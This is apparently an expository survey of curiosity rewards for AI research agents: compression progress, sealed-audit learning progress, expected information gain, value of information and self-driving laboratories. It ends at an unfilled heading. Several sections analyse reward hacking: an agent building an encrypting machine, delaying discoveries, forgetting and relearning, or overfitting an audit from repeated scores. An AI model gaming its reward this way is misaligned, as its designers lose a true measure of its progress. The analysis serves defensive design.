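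total reward = bits needed for each observation when it arrived, added up − bits needed for the whole history at the end.

The agent earns the most reward when everything it sees is as hard as possible to describe at first and as easy as possible later. The total reward can never exceed the number of bits its sensors have received, and the encrypting machine brings it to more than 99.999% of that limit. Nature provides far less reward, because much of what an agent sees is either predictable from the start or permanently noisy.

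The same calculation implies that the agent should not discover things too early. If it finds the law of gravity after 10 falls instead of 1,000, it saves only 7,400 bits, because each of the other 990 falls is recorded in 210 bits as it arrives and leaves nothing to save. The agent ends up with the same law and the same 210,500-bit record either way, but it earns over 100 times more reward by finding the law late. An agent that could plan far enough ahead would have a reason to delay the decisive experiment while it collected more unexplained data.

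### Limits on computing time

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) analyses a similar objection that Steve Rayhawk made in 2009. Rayhawk's version uses a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short number called a seed into a long sequence that looks random. A seed of n bits produces a sequence of 2ⁿ bits, so 30 bits are enough for about a billion. The agent stores the sequence, looks up the seed, and then needs to keep only the seed and the generator. The reward for this compression can be arbitrarily large, even though almost everyone would find the exercise boring.

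Looks shows that the size of the reward depends on how the agent counts computing time. If computing time isn't counted, finding the seed earns no reward. The agent can store the generator, the opening bits of the sequence, and an instruction to try every seed until one reproduces those bits. That program is already about as short as one containing the seed. The same method works in principle for a 256-bit key, although the search might take 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or about 10⁷⁷.

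Schmidhuber also offers a version of C that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, so each doubling of the running time adds one bit. If each attempt at the key takes about 2⁸ steps, the search adds 264 bits. Decrypting the stream with the key takes about 2³⁰ steps and adds 30 bits. The key is then worth the difference, 234 bits. In Rayhawk's version, the seed is worth even less, only about the logarithm of its length, because producing such a long sequence takes almost as long as finding its seed.

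| How the agent counts computing time | Bits before the key | Bits after the key | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time is free | 5,286 | 5,286 | 0 |
| One bit for each doubling of running time | 5,550 | 5,316 | 234 |
| The program must finish in practice | 1,000,000,000 | 5,286 | 999,994,714 |

In the first two rows, the agent gets credit for a search it could never complete. A real agent has to store the billion bits until it sees the key, so the last row applies. Schmidhuber himself expects a practical compressor to keep up with incoming data using a fixed number of instructions per second. As Looks notes, the theory is meant for agents with limited computing power, and the objection affects exactly those agents.

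### Impatience and foresight

Agents in reinforcement learning usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor such as 0.99 for each step of delay. A key revealed after three hours would then be worth very little. But the machine can reveal a new key every second. If each second brings 100,000 bits of stream and a 256-bit key, the agent still saves 99,744 bits per second, almost the maximum. Schmidhuber also advises avoiding discounting wherever possible because it distorts the real rewards.

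Discounting matters more to how well the theory describes people. Looks points out that people and many animals discount hyperbolically, so that a reward r after a delay t is worth roughly r/(1 + t). Suppose someone can have 6 units of pleasure on one day or 10 on the next. Ten days before the first day, the larger reward seems better, at 0.83 against 0.55. When the first day arrives, the smaller reward is worth 6 and the larger only 5, so the person takes the smaller one. Such a person will tend to skip to the good parts of a work of art and enjoy it less overall. Looks suggests that people therefore find experiences most rewarding when the experience sets the pace. A detective story read in order does this and, a little like the encrypting machine, holds back the one fact that makes sense of the rest.

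The agent still earns the reward when it knows that a key is coming, because the formula counts bits saved rather than the controller's surprise. As with a red box, the agent can be sure that it will learn something from the machine without knowing what. The reward disappears only if the agent has the key before it sees the stream. The agent cannot choose a key itself and then forget it, because it stores everything it does, but it can press a button on a machine that chooses one at random.

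An agent that has never seen the encryption machine reveal a key would probably walk away from it, because Schmidhuber's controller is supposed to get bored with data that have resisted compression and seem likely to keep doing so. A simple learner would have to find the machine by accident, and would probably never manage to build one. A more capable agent could work out from a cryptography textbook that such a machine would be worth building. Designers can therefore learn only so much from early tests, in which a weak agent might explore its world just as they hoped. Yudkowsky uses the example to make the general point that designers will not foresee which action scores highest, because a capable AI searches through more possible actions than they can.

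The machine is still a thought experiment, though systems that write their own mathematical problems have drifted towards contrived ones. Schmidhuber concedes that one can always design an environment in which curiosity makes an agent do worse at its other tasks. Yudkowsky objects that a capable agent has a reason to build such an environment for itself.

Looks's remedy is weighted compression progress, in which bits saved on some data count for more than bits saved on others. Pseudorandom sequences would have a weight of zero, while books and pictures of faces would count. This fits people well, since they care far more about faces and relationships than about most other data of equal complexity. But Looks bases the weights on what matters to humans, which gives up the claim that compression alone determines what is worth studying.

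### Measuring progress on data the agent cannot choose

The encrypting machine would also be useless if the agent's reward depended on some other set of data. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, develop this idea. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people, or programs, try to maximize it. Their agent may train on whatever it likes, but somebody sets aside a fixed collection of test data, the sealed audit, which the agent can neither choose nor change. The reward at step t is

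r(t) = E(t − 1) − E(t),

where E is the average error of the agent's predictions on the audit. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the correct answer, so it corresponds to the length of a compressed record. The reward is negative whenever the agent gets worse.

Suppose the error goes from 5 to 3, up to 4, and then down to 2. The rewards are 2, −1 and 2, which add up to 3, exactly the difference between the first error and the last. This always happens, because each intermediate error appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

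r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T) = E(0) − E(T).

This is a telescoping sum, so no sequence of actions can earn a large total unless the agent's predictions on the audit end up better. Schmidhuber's reward has no such guarantee because his agent's history, unlike a fixed audit, keeps growing, and each new observation adds bits that the agent can later save. Mittal and Gupta checked this result and the main steps of the others in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematical proofs.

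They also prove a limit, which they call the entropy floor, on how much reward an agent can earn from noise. Suppose the audit includes tosses of a fair coin and the agent initially gives heads a probability of 90%. Its average error is about 1.74 bits per toss. The best possible prediction, 50%, still has an error of 1 bit, so the agent can earn at most 0.74 bits, however long it studies the coin.

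In practice an audit is a finite sample, and an agent may do better on the sample than on the kind of data it represents. Let Δ be the largest such discrepancy for any model the agent could reach. The total reward can then exceed the true improvement by at most 2Δ, once for the first error and once for the last, regardless of how many steps come between. For N models fixed in advance, n audit items, a largest possible error of R and a probability of at least 1 − δ,

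Δ ≤ R × √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n).

With 8,000 models, an audit of 200 items and a largest error of 4.6, Δ is at most 0.82 with 95% probability, so the reward could overstate progress by up to 1.64. Four times as many items would halve this limit. In experiments, Δ shrank at almost exactly the predicted rate as the audit grew.

### Four ways to lose the guarantee

The guarantee fails if the designer removes the negative rewards. An agent could then collect reward by forgetting and relearning, as it could with absolute learning progress. When Mittal and Gupta made a model alternate between better and worse states, the positive rewards alone added up to 1.42, although the model got worse by 0.07 overall.

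It also fails if the agent's progress is measured on data that the agent selects for itself. In that experiment, progress was between 29 and 30 on the agent's own data but only about 0.73 on the sealed audit, so measuring on the agent's own data overstated its improvement by a factor of about 40. When the researchers biased the data selection as much as possible, progress on the audit became slightly negative. This is the most damaging result for Schmidhuber's original proposal, in which the agent's own history is the only test.

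A model with enough capacity can memorize the audit if it trains on it. With an audit of 24 items, the apparent progress was 2.39, but on fresh data the model got worse by 1.50. People would most like to apply Mittal and Gupta's guarantee to large neural networks, but these can memorize so much that Δ may be too large for the bound to be informative.

An agent can overfit an audit without seeing its items if it receives scores often enough. The researchers let a program propose 8,000 changes to a model and see only the resulting scores on an audit of 200 items. Its apparent progress exceeded its true progress by 3.24, about twice the limit of 1.64, in all 20 runs. The limit assumes that models are chosen without knowledge of the audit, but this program used earlier scores to choose each new model. The excess stayed below the limit when the researchers drew a fresh subset of items for each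 score, rounded the scores, or released a new score only when it clearly beat the best so far. The attack also failed against audits of 3,200 items or more.

### What the audit gained, and who picked it

Mittal and Gupta then compared several rewards for choosing what a model should practise. The model learned to transform small coloured grids according to hidden rules. There were 24 kinds of puzzle with a rule to learn and 8 kinds that were pure noise. In each experiment, a scheduling program used one of the rewards to divide 5,000 training steps among the 32 kinds, and the researchers repeated each experiment 20 times. For comparison, an "oracle" scheduler that always skipped the noise puzzles shows the best result one could reasonably expect.

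| How the system chose its practice | Accuracy | Share of practice spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.391 | 0% |
| Progress on the sealed audit | 0.387 | 21.9% |
| Uniform random choice | 0.376 | 25.0% |
| Random network distillation | 0.371 | 25.1% |
| Error on features tied to actions | 0.347 | 17.9% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4% |

Prediction error again led to the noisy-television problem, and the system spent half of its practice on noise. Audit progress gave the best accuracy of any reward and closed nearly three quarters of the gap between random choice and the oracle, but that gap was only 0.015, so there was little to gain from choosing well. With audit progress, the system also spent almost as much practice on noise as it did with random choice. The reward based on features tied to actions avoided noise better but led to worse accuracy, so avoiding noise is not sufficient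 for good accuracy. The experiment is much stronger evidence against prediction error than for preferring audit progress to random choice.

The audit solves Yudkowsky's problem because whoever chose its contents did not include the encrypted streams. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that their result does not guarantee that the audit covers everything its users care about. In their experiment, the researchers chose the puzzles. For a scientific agent, someone would have to choose which measurements count, and the agent would receive no reward for discoveries about anything else. An audit that physicists compiled in 1890 would have contained no measurements of radioactivity, which was discovered in 1896. Adding new kinds of data later would fix this, but the rewards would no longer telescope across the change. If the agent had any say in the additions, it could also propose data that it already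 knew how to compress.

### Predicting where the next breakthrough will come

Herrmann and Schmidhuber want a measure that an agent can use before it spends effort on a topic, so they ask whether the agent's past progress on that topic can indicate how much progress remains.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber treat everything the agent already knows as one compressed string of bits and add the new data to the end. Random data only make the string longer. Data with a pattern of their own, like wallpaper, may be easy to compress separately. Other data are related to what the agent already knows, so each helps to compress the other. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider this last kind the most interesting, and it includes laws of nature that explain old observations along with new ones.

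For any such string, one can plot the length of the shortest description the agent could find against the amount of computing it uses. The line stays level until more computing makes a shorter description possible, and it may drop several times. For a million digits of pi, there would be a long level stretch, then an enormous drop once the agent had enough computing to run a program that generates them. The agent sees the graph only up to the amount of computing it has used so far, and has to guess whether the line will drop again.

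Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the best guide to whether compressed length will drop further is the time since its last drop, which they call the stagnation length, s. The probability of any further drop is roughly 2⁻ˢ, so it falls from 1/8 when s is 3 to about 1/1,000 when s is 10. The expected number of bits still to save falls at the same exponential rate. The size of the last drop and the number of earlier ones hardly matter. Many existing systems, such as MAGELLAN, instead choose the task with the largest recent improvement.

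These formulas hold only up to a factor that may grow as a power of the length of the data, so they describe a trend and do not give usable odds. They also measure s in bits of added complexity in the agent's models. To convert s into running time, Herrmann and Schmidhuber use the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that a program of a given length can run before it stops. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so most of the running times in the theory are physically impossible.

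The result also depends on the agent's prior over all possible strings. The length prior makes short strings likely, while the algorithmic prior makes strings likely if a short program produces them. If 20 bits remain between the current description and the complexity already explored, an agent using the algorithmic prior should consider a further drop about 19 times as likely as it would under the length prior, and expect about 95 times as much progress. Under the speed prior, which also penalizes long running times, it should expect almost no further progress, because any shorter description would probably have turned up already. The choice of prior therefore determines how long the agent should persist with a problem, but the theory does not establish which prior fits the real world.

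To see whether the pattern holds for realistic running times, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every program up to a certain length on three very simple kinds of computer, for up to 100,000 steps each:

- about 120 million 2-tag systems, which repeatedly delete the first two letters of a word and add new ones at the end
- about 34 million starting patterns for Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell changes according to its own colour and its neighbours'
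- about 2.3 billion programs in Brainfuck, a programming language with only eight commands, of which they used seven

All three can in principle carry out any computation. On each, strings that had recently become more compressible tended to keep doing so, and the remaining progress fell on average towards zero as the stagnation length grew. The results for the speed prior were less pessimistic than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes quickly.

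The agreement across three such different machines suggests that the pattern does not depend on the details of any one machine. But the strings came from running all tiny programs, and scientific data may not resemble them. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that weather and living things have regularities at many levels, so each discovery leads to another. For such subjects, a long history of steady progress should count for more than it does in their theorems, but they do not yet know how to define a prior that reflects this. Late breakthroughs are also possible, though rare, under the priors used in the theorems.

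The rule also doesn't protect an agent from the encrypting machine. If the agent tracks progress by source, it would rank a machine that reveals a new key every second above every natural phenomenon it could study, because the machine would always have just produced a breakthrough.

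## Expected information gain and the value of information

Learning progress and compression progress measure what a system has already learned. A laboratory that can run only ten experiments needs a score it can compute before running any of them. Dennis Lindley's 1956 paper *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* proposed one, expected information gain, for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach decisions. That purpose makes it an obvious candidate for a research drive without human goals. Decision theorists developed a rival score, the value of information, which measures how much a result would improve a later choice, and the two scores can rank experiments very differently.

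### Averaging over results that nobody has seen yet

To compute expected information gain, a program needs a chosen unknown, a prior over its possible values, and a model that gives the probability of each result for each value. For every result the experiment might have, the program works out the posterior and calculates the Bayesian surprise, which is the divergence of that posterior from the prior. It then averages:

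expected information gain = Σ p(y) × D(y),

where p(y) is the probability of result y and D(y) is the Bayesian surprise that y would cause.

With the coin from the drawer, which is either fair or two-headed, the program expects heads three times out of four, so the surprises of 0.08 bits for heads and 1 bit for tails average 0.31 bits. This is also the coin's reducible uncertainty. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, show why the two match. The average surprise always equals both of these differences:

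- H(unknown) − average H(unknown, once the result is in)
- H(result) − average H(result, if the unknown were known)

For the coin, these are 1 − 0.69 and 0.81 − 0.50, which both equal 0.31. Information theorists call this quantity the mutual information between the unknown and the result.

The last formula gives zero for a noisy television, because knowing the unknown quantity would not make the static easier to predict. If every available experiment is equally noisy, the subtracted term is the same for all of them, so the program can safely pick the experiment whose result is hardest to predict. This rule can fail when some experiments are noisier than others.

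Bayesian surprise and the fall in entropy have the same expected value, but they can differ for a single result. Suppose a chemist is 90% sure that a compound binds to a protein, and runs a test that is right nine times out of ten. A negative result lowers her confidence to 50%. Entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, which counts as a loss of information, but the Bayesian surprise is 0.74 bits because her confidence changed substantially. A positive result raises her confidence to 99%, for a surprise of only 0.10 bits. Before the test, both measures give an expected gain of 0.21 bits. After a negative result, an agent rewarded for falling entropy would be penalized, while an agent rewarded for Bayesian surprise would receive its largest reward. Some research agents use Bayesian surprise as a reward, with a language model's stated beliefs as the prior and posterior.

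*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) points out that the expected gains of the individual steps in a series of experiments add up to the expected gain of the whole series. No series can remove more uncertainty than there was at the start, so a program can never expect more than 1 bit in total from finding out which kind of coin it has. This limit is a safeguard that compression progress lacks. An agent whose chosen unknown is the strength of gravity would gain nothing from Yudkowsky's encrypting machine, because the keys carry no information about gravity. The safeguard disappears if the designer defines the unknown as everything the agent might ever observe, because each new key or banknote then adds to what there is to learn.

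Expected information gain also takes a lot of computing, because the program has to calculate how its probabilities would change after each of many simulated results. With the standard simulation method, reducing the mean squared error by a factor of ten usually takes about 32 times as much computing. Rainforth and colleagues consider this a major reason why scientists have used expected information gain less than they could, and describe newer methods that avoid much of the computation.

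### What a result is worth to someone with a decision to make

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961, and Ronald Howard in 1966, worked out how much a decision-maker should be willing to give up to see a result before acting. Let Z be the unknown, and let U(a) be the expected utility of action a, meaning how good its outcome will be on average by the decision-maker's own standards. The two scores are then:

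expected information gain = H(Z) − Σ p(y) × H(Z given y)

value of information = Σ p(y) × max U(a given y) − max U(a)

Here "max" means the utility of the best available action. Expected information gain compares uncertainty before the experiment with the average uncertainty after it. The value of information makes the same comparison for the utility the decision-maker can expect.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses the example of a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy has a utility of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping it has a utility of, say, 0.5. The physician should therefore order a biopsy only if the disease is more likely than not. Suppose its probability is 30%, so the physician should skip the biopsy. One scan would move the probability to either 45% or 15%, with equal chances. This scan has an expected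 information gain of 0.08 bits, but its value is zero because the physician would skip the biopsy after either result. Another scan would move the probability to either 60% or 0%, also with equal chances. At 60% the physician would order the biopsy, for an expected utility of 0.6, and at 0% would skip it, for a utility of 0.5. The average is 0.55, so the scan is worth 0.05.

The value of information, before subtracting the cost of the experiment, can't be negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore the result. But it can be misleadingly low if the calculation covers only the next step. Building a better microscope, for example, may not change any decision by itself, and its value comes from the experiments it makes possible. Including that value requires planning the whole sequence of later experiments, which usually takes far too much computation, so the search rules in self-driving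 laboratories mostly cover only the next step or so.

### A fair bit that hardly matters

*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) studies programs that carry out many calculations and then return one answer, so each calculation is useful only if it improves that answer. The same mathematics applies to experiments. In Tuisov's example, a program has to report two independent bits, X and W, but can look up only one of them first. X is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and W is 1 with probability q. An error about W adds 1/(1 + ε) to the loss and an error about X adds ε/(1 + ε), so the largest possible loss is 1. For instance, X might be which of two equally reliable factories made a batch of medicine, and W whether the batch is contaminated.

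Let q be 0.1 and ε be 0.01. If the program looks nothing up, it has to guess X and is wrong half the time, for an expected loss of 0.005. It reports that W is 0 and is wrong one time in ten, for an expected loss of 0.099. Looking up a bit removes the loss from that bit.

| Bit | Probability of 1 | Weight of an error | Expected information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 bit | 0.005 |
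| W | 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 bits | 0.099 |

A program that maximizes information gain looks up X, although learning X is worth only a twentieth as much as learning W. The ratio of the two values is ε/(2q), so it shrinks towards zero as errors about X matter less, while the information gains stay the same. Tuisov uses this to prove that for any positive fraction, however small, there is a problem in which maximizing information gain selects an option worth less than that fraction of the best one. The failure does not come from collecting information irrelevant to the decision, because the unknown here is the correct answer itself.

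Information gain does set an upper limit on value. If the loss depends only on the unknown and the chosen action, and can never exceed L, then

value of information ≤ L × √(I/2),

where I is the expected information gain in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). An experiment with an expected gain of 0.001 bits therefore can't be worth more than 2% of the largest possible loss. For X, the limit is 0.59 and the true value is 0.005, so a high limit means very little. An agent could use information gain to discard useless experiments, but it would need something else to choose among the rest.

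### Bernardo's scientist

The obvious remedy, using the value of information instead, requires someone to say how good each outcome would be. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, objects that scientists usually have no clear idea of the utility of their results and cannot be expected to have one. He shows that expected information gain is itself a value of information for a scientist whose only decision is what to report.

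Suppose the scientist publishes a probability for each possible value of the unknown, and someone who later learns the truth scores the report. Bernardo wants the score to be strictly proper, which means that scientists can expect the best score only by reporting what they really believe. He also wants it to be local, so that it depends only on the probability the report gave to the true value. If the score also varies smoothly with the report, it must have the form

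score = A × log q(true value) + B(true value),

where q is the reported probability, A is a positive constant and B can be any function, since the scientist has no influence over it. The best report is then the scientist's actual belief, and its expected score is −A times the entropy of that belief, plus the average of B. An experiment lowers the entropy on average and leaves the average of B unchanged, because the possible posteriors average out to the prior. The expected improvement in the score is therefore exactly A times the expected information gain.

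For the coin, the best report before the toss gives each kind a probability of one half and scores −1, using logarithms to base 2. After the toss, the average score is −0.69. The toss is therefore worth 0.31 to this scientist, which equals its expected information gain in bits.

The demand for honesty is easy to accept, but locality is less obvious. *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, a later essay with the same title, calls locality reasonable but harder to motivate. Suppose two chemists each give a probability of 70% to a metal's true melting point. One puts the other 30% on a value one degree away, and the other puts it on a value a thousand degrees away. Their local scores are identical, though an engineer building a furnace would much prefer the first report. Locality also adds no restriction for a yes-or-no unknown, because the probability of the true answer then fixes the whole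 report, and many other scores are strictly proper too.

Guo and colleagues point out that any utility function can be turned into a proper score for beliefs. The score is the utility of the action that would be best if the reported belief were right. In the biopsy example, the physician's reported probability affects the score only by being above or below 50%. Honest reporting never lowers the physician's expected score, but a report of 60% scores the same as one of 99%, so the score isn't strictly proper. Bernardo's conditions rule out such scores, so his result doesn't cover most people who have a particular decision to make. It justifies information gain for someone who wants accurate beliefs about the chosen unknown for their own sake, though that person would still prefer reading a banknote's serial number to finding out whether a drug works.

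### Experiments that are better for every decision

Some comparisons between experiments do not depend on what anyone wants. David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) studied a definition by which one experiment is more informative than another if every decision-maker can do at least as well with it, whatever the possible losses. His *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) extended earlier proofs that different ways of making this comparison agree.

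QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* illustrates the theorem with two signals about a yes-or-no question, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Anyone with the better signal can imitate the worse one by reversing a third of its readings at random, so the better signal is at least as useful for any decision. Statisticians call the noisier version a garbling. Blackwell's theorem states that one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when the other is a garbling of it. The better experiment also reduces uncertainty at least as much by every measure in a broad family that includes entropy, so expected information gain never ranks a garbling above the original.

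But the ordering leaves many pairs of experiments unranked. Suppose the program with the coin can either toss it once or use a scanner that identifies the kind of coin correctly 80% of the time. The toss has the higher expected information gain, 0.31 bits against 0.28. Someone who has to bet on the kind of coin should choose the scanner, because after one toss the best guess is right only 75% of the time. Someone who may use the coin only if it is certainly fair should choose the toss, because tails would prove the coin is fair and no scanner result could. Neither experiment is a garbling of the other, and no general rule can pick the better experiment for both people.

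The same is true of Tuisov's two bits, because nobody can produce a reading of W by adding noise to X. Blackwell's ordering can't even rank two thermometers whose errors are spread evenly over ranges of 1 and 1.5 degrees. Chen (2025), in *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order*, ranks more experiments by considering only choices between two actions and collections of such choices, so the rankings apply only to people whose decisions have that form.

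Expected information gain ranks every pair, and there is a good argument for using it when nobody knows what a result will be for. Suppose that everyone who might act on whether the coin is fair has their own threshold t, and acts only if the probability that it is fair exceeds t. For each person, the loss is t for acting wrongly and 1 − t for wrongly holding back. The value of an experiment, summed over all thresholds from 0 to 1 with a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) for each, equals its expected information gain in nats, so information gain is a compromise among many possible users. The toss ranks above the scanner because the weights are largest near 0 and 1, where people need to be almost certain before they hold back or act.

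This argument covers different uses of one fact, but a research drive also has to guide the choice among facts. If someone had no idea whether X or W would matter later, choosing the one with more bits would be defensible. Researchers rarely know so little. They may not know what a new drug target will lead to, but they can be fairly sure it will be more useful than a serial number, and a program that counts bits doesn't use this knowledge.

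### Someone has to choose the unknown

Rainforth and colleagues note that a designer can define an expected information gain for almost any quantity, including a physical constant, the highest point of a function or a future prediction. This flexibility is useful, but someone must choose a quantity before the formula can determine what to study.

Huan and colleagues show how much the best experiment depends on what the experimenter wants to learn. They simulate a pollutant that spreads from an unknown source and drifts towards one corner of a square. The experimenter can place a single sensor. If the goal is to locate the source, the best places for the sensor are roughly a fifth of the square's width from its centre. If the goal is to predict the concentration at a particular spot at a later time, the best places are markedly different, even though the physics, the sensor and the prior are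 the same.

Designers often choose all the parameters of a model as the unknown, and this choice affects which measurements a program selects. Suppose a weather model has two independent parameters, one for the air at ground level and one for the stratosphere, with prior variances of 3 and 15. A measurement of either parameter has an error variance of 1. If the uncertainties are Gaussian, a measurement is expected to give ½ log₂(1 + prior variance) bits about its parameter, or 1 bit at ground level and 2 bits in the stratosphere. A program that selects measurements to maximize expected information about all the parameters would therefore send a balloon to the stratosphere. If its users only want to predict the next measurement at ground level, the balloon gives no information about it, while a measurement at ground level gives 0.6 bits.

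Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues found this problem in active learning, in which a program chooses the examples it will learn from. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023), they showed that a program trying to learn about all of a model's parameters can select data that are irrelevant to the predictions people want from it. Their alternative, expected predictive information gain, is

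average over future inputs x* of I(result at x; result at x*),

where x is the example the program might learn from next and I is mutual information. The program looks for examples that would help it predict the cases it will later face.

This fixes the weather example, but only because someone has specified the future inputs. For a program that sorts medical images, the designer can use the kinds of image that hospitals send. Basic research has no such list of inputs, and whoever writes one decides which questions matter, as does the person who chooses the contents of Mittal and Gupta's sealed audit. A designer could avoid writing a list by including every prediction anyone could make, but then predictions about the serial numbers would count again.

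### When the model is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the program's hypotheses include the true one. Suppose instead that a coin is fair, but the program considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 70% of the time or 30% of the time, and starts by giving them equal probability. The program's initial uncertainty is 1 bit, so it should expect to earn at most 1 bit of reward in total. But each head favours one hypothesis and each tail favours the other, so its belief never settles. In 10,000 tosses, it will return to even odds about 80 times on average. The toss after each return causes a Bayesian surprise of 0.12 bits, and those tosses alone add up to more than 9 bits. The program is again collecting rewards from noise, even though its reward should be immune to the noisy-television problem.

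An experiment can also leave a program worse off than before. Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, measure this by averaging

log(posterior probability of the true value / prior probability of the true value)

over the results that the real process produces, rather than those the model predicts. Suppose a program starts at even odds and trusts a test to be right 90% of the time, when it is really right 70% of the time. The program expects to gain 0.53 bits. In reality, it gains 0.85 bits when the test is right and loses 2.32 bits when the test is wrong, for an average loss of 0.10 bits. If it had known the true accuracy, the same test would have given it 0.12 bits.

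Choosing experiments by information gain can make such errors harder to notice, because the program uses its model both to interpret the data and to choose the next experiment. Catanach and Das warn that it may keep running similar experiments and end up with a poor set of data. A scientist who measured at random might be more likely to notice the error.

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, tested this on a program that chose 30 places, one after another, to measure signals from two hidden objects. With an accurate model, the program concentrated its measurements around the objects and found both. When the researchers corrupted some of the readings, it found neither. They then gave less weight to readings far from the program's predictions, both when it updated its estimates and when it chose the next place to measure, and it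 found both objects again. But in a task about drug concentrations over time, with only five measurements, this cautious version learned more slowly and so did worse than the ordinary one when the model was accurate.

Bernardo's defence also depends on having the right model, as Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues point out in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026). They treat experimental design as a game against an opponent who may change how the data arise, within a set distance of the experimenter's model. The best strategy is to take the probability the model gives each observation and raise it to a power α between 0 and 1 before updating. If α is 0.115, about nine observations count as much as one normally would. The corresponding score also penalizes experiments whose information gain varies widely between results.

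Abdulsamad and colleagues simulated 10,000 experiments on each of two problems where the model was wrong. In the first, they fitted a straight line to data with more extreme errors than the model assumed. The second was an A/B test, which compares the success rates of two options, and its results varied more than the model allowed. The table gives the typical error in the final estimates.

| Problem and method of updating | Random experiments | Experiments chosen for information |
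|---|---|---|
| Straight line, ordinary | 0.682 | 0.257 |
| Straight line, cautious (α = 0.056) | 0.462 | 0.247 |
| A/B test, ordinary | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| A/B test, cautious (α = 0.115) | 0.090 | 0.071 |

Choosing experiments for information helped greatly with the straight line, even though the model was wrong. In the A/B test, it was barely better than choosing at random until the researchers also used the cautious method, which cut the error by a third. A wrong model does not always make information gain useless, but the harm is hard to predict. The experimenter also has to choose α before seeing any data, a choice Abdulsamad and colleagues describe as a subjective judgement about how far to trust the model.

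This kind of caution helps when the truth is close to the model, but it can't help a program discover an explanation that the model leaves out, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. In the 1890s, Lord Rayleigh found that nitrogen taken from the air was slightly denser than nitrogen made from chemical compounds. The difference led him and William Ramsay to discover argon, but a program whose only unknown was the density of nitrogen would have treated it as measurement error. Catanach and Das propose a separate score for how well an experiment could show that a model is wrong. To compute it, a program needs a specific alternative to compare with the model, so in Rayleigh's case someone would first have had to suspect an unknown gas.

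## Exploration and optimization in self-driving laboratories

Programs already use scores like these to choose real experiments. In a self-driving laboratory, a program fits a model to the results so far, applies a rule to choose the next experiment, has robots carry it out, updates the model with the result, and repeats the cycle. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (Torresi and Friederich, 2025) describes such laboratories as working toward "human-directed goals". The most widely used method is Bayesian optimization, which looks for the best value of some property in as few experiments as possible. A few laboratories have instead let the program explore with no property to maximize, which is the nearest thing in physical science to a test of research without human goals.

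### Predicting experiments that nobody has run

The program needs a prediction for every experiment it could run, and an estimate of how wrong each prediction may be. Many laboratories get both from a Gaussian process. *Targeted materials discovery using Bayesian algorithm execution* (Chitturi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a probability distribution over plausible functions. If a chemist varies one ingredient, each function is a curve linking the amount of that ingredient to a property of the product. Before the first experiment, almost any smooth curve is possible. Each measurement makes curves that pass far from it unlikely. For an untried recipe, the program uses the average of the plausible curves as its prediction and their spread as its uncertainty. The spread is small near recipes the robot has already made and grows with distance from them.

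The program's uncertainty grows with distance from existing measurements, at a rate that depends on how smooth the program assumes the curves to be. Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson (2026) warn in *BEACON* that a standard Gaussian process can smooth over abrupt jumps, such as the point where a material changes phase. If no early measurement falls inside a small region of unusual behaviour, the model may never indicate that the region is worth measuring.

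### One set of predictions, three different choices

The simplest rule is pure exploration, which runs the experiment with the largest uncertainty. If all experiments are equally noisy, this is also the one with the highest expected information gain about the curve. A second rule, expected improvement, uses the average of

max(result − best result so far, 0),

so a result that falls short of the best counts as zero, however bad it is. A third, the upper confidence bound, adds the prediction to β times the uncertainty, where β is a number that somebody has to choose.

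Suppose a chemist wants a strong glue. The strongest so far scores 70, and the program has predicted scores for three new recipes, with the uncertainty given as a standard deviation.

| Recipe | Predicted strength | Uncertainty | Expected improvement | Upper confidence bound (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 3 | 4.1 | 80 |
| B | 68 | 8 | 2.3 | 84 |
| C | 40 | 15 | 0.1 | 70 |

Expected improvement ranks the recipes A, B, C, and pure exploration reverses that order. The upper confidence bound picks B, but it would pick A if β were below 1.2 and C if β were above 4. So one setting, β, can determine whether the program explores or optimizes.

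C will probably make a weak glue, so a program searching for strong glues would hardly ever try it. But someone who wants a removable glue, with a strength between 35 and 45, should start with C, which has a 26% chance of landing in that range, compared with 0.2% for B. *NIMO* (2026) presents a software platform for automated materials laboratories that can choose candidates this way. Users enter a range for each property, and the program picks the candidate most likely to fall within all the ranges.

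In pure exploration with a Gaussian process, if the assumed smoothness stays fixed, the uncertainty depends only on where the program has measured, not on the results. The program could therefore list all its experiments in advance, and even an astonishing result would not change the list. In practice, most programs re-estimate the smoothness as data come in, so results have some influence, but this is still far from the way a scientist goes back to take another look at something strange.

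### A robot that set itself random targets

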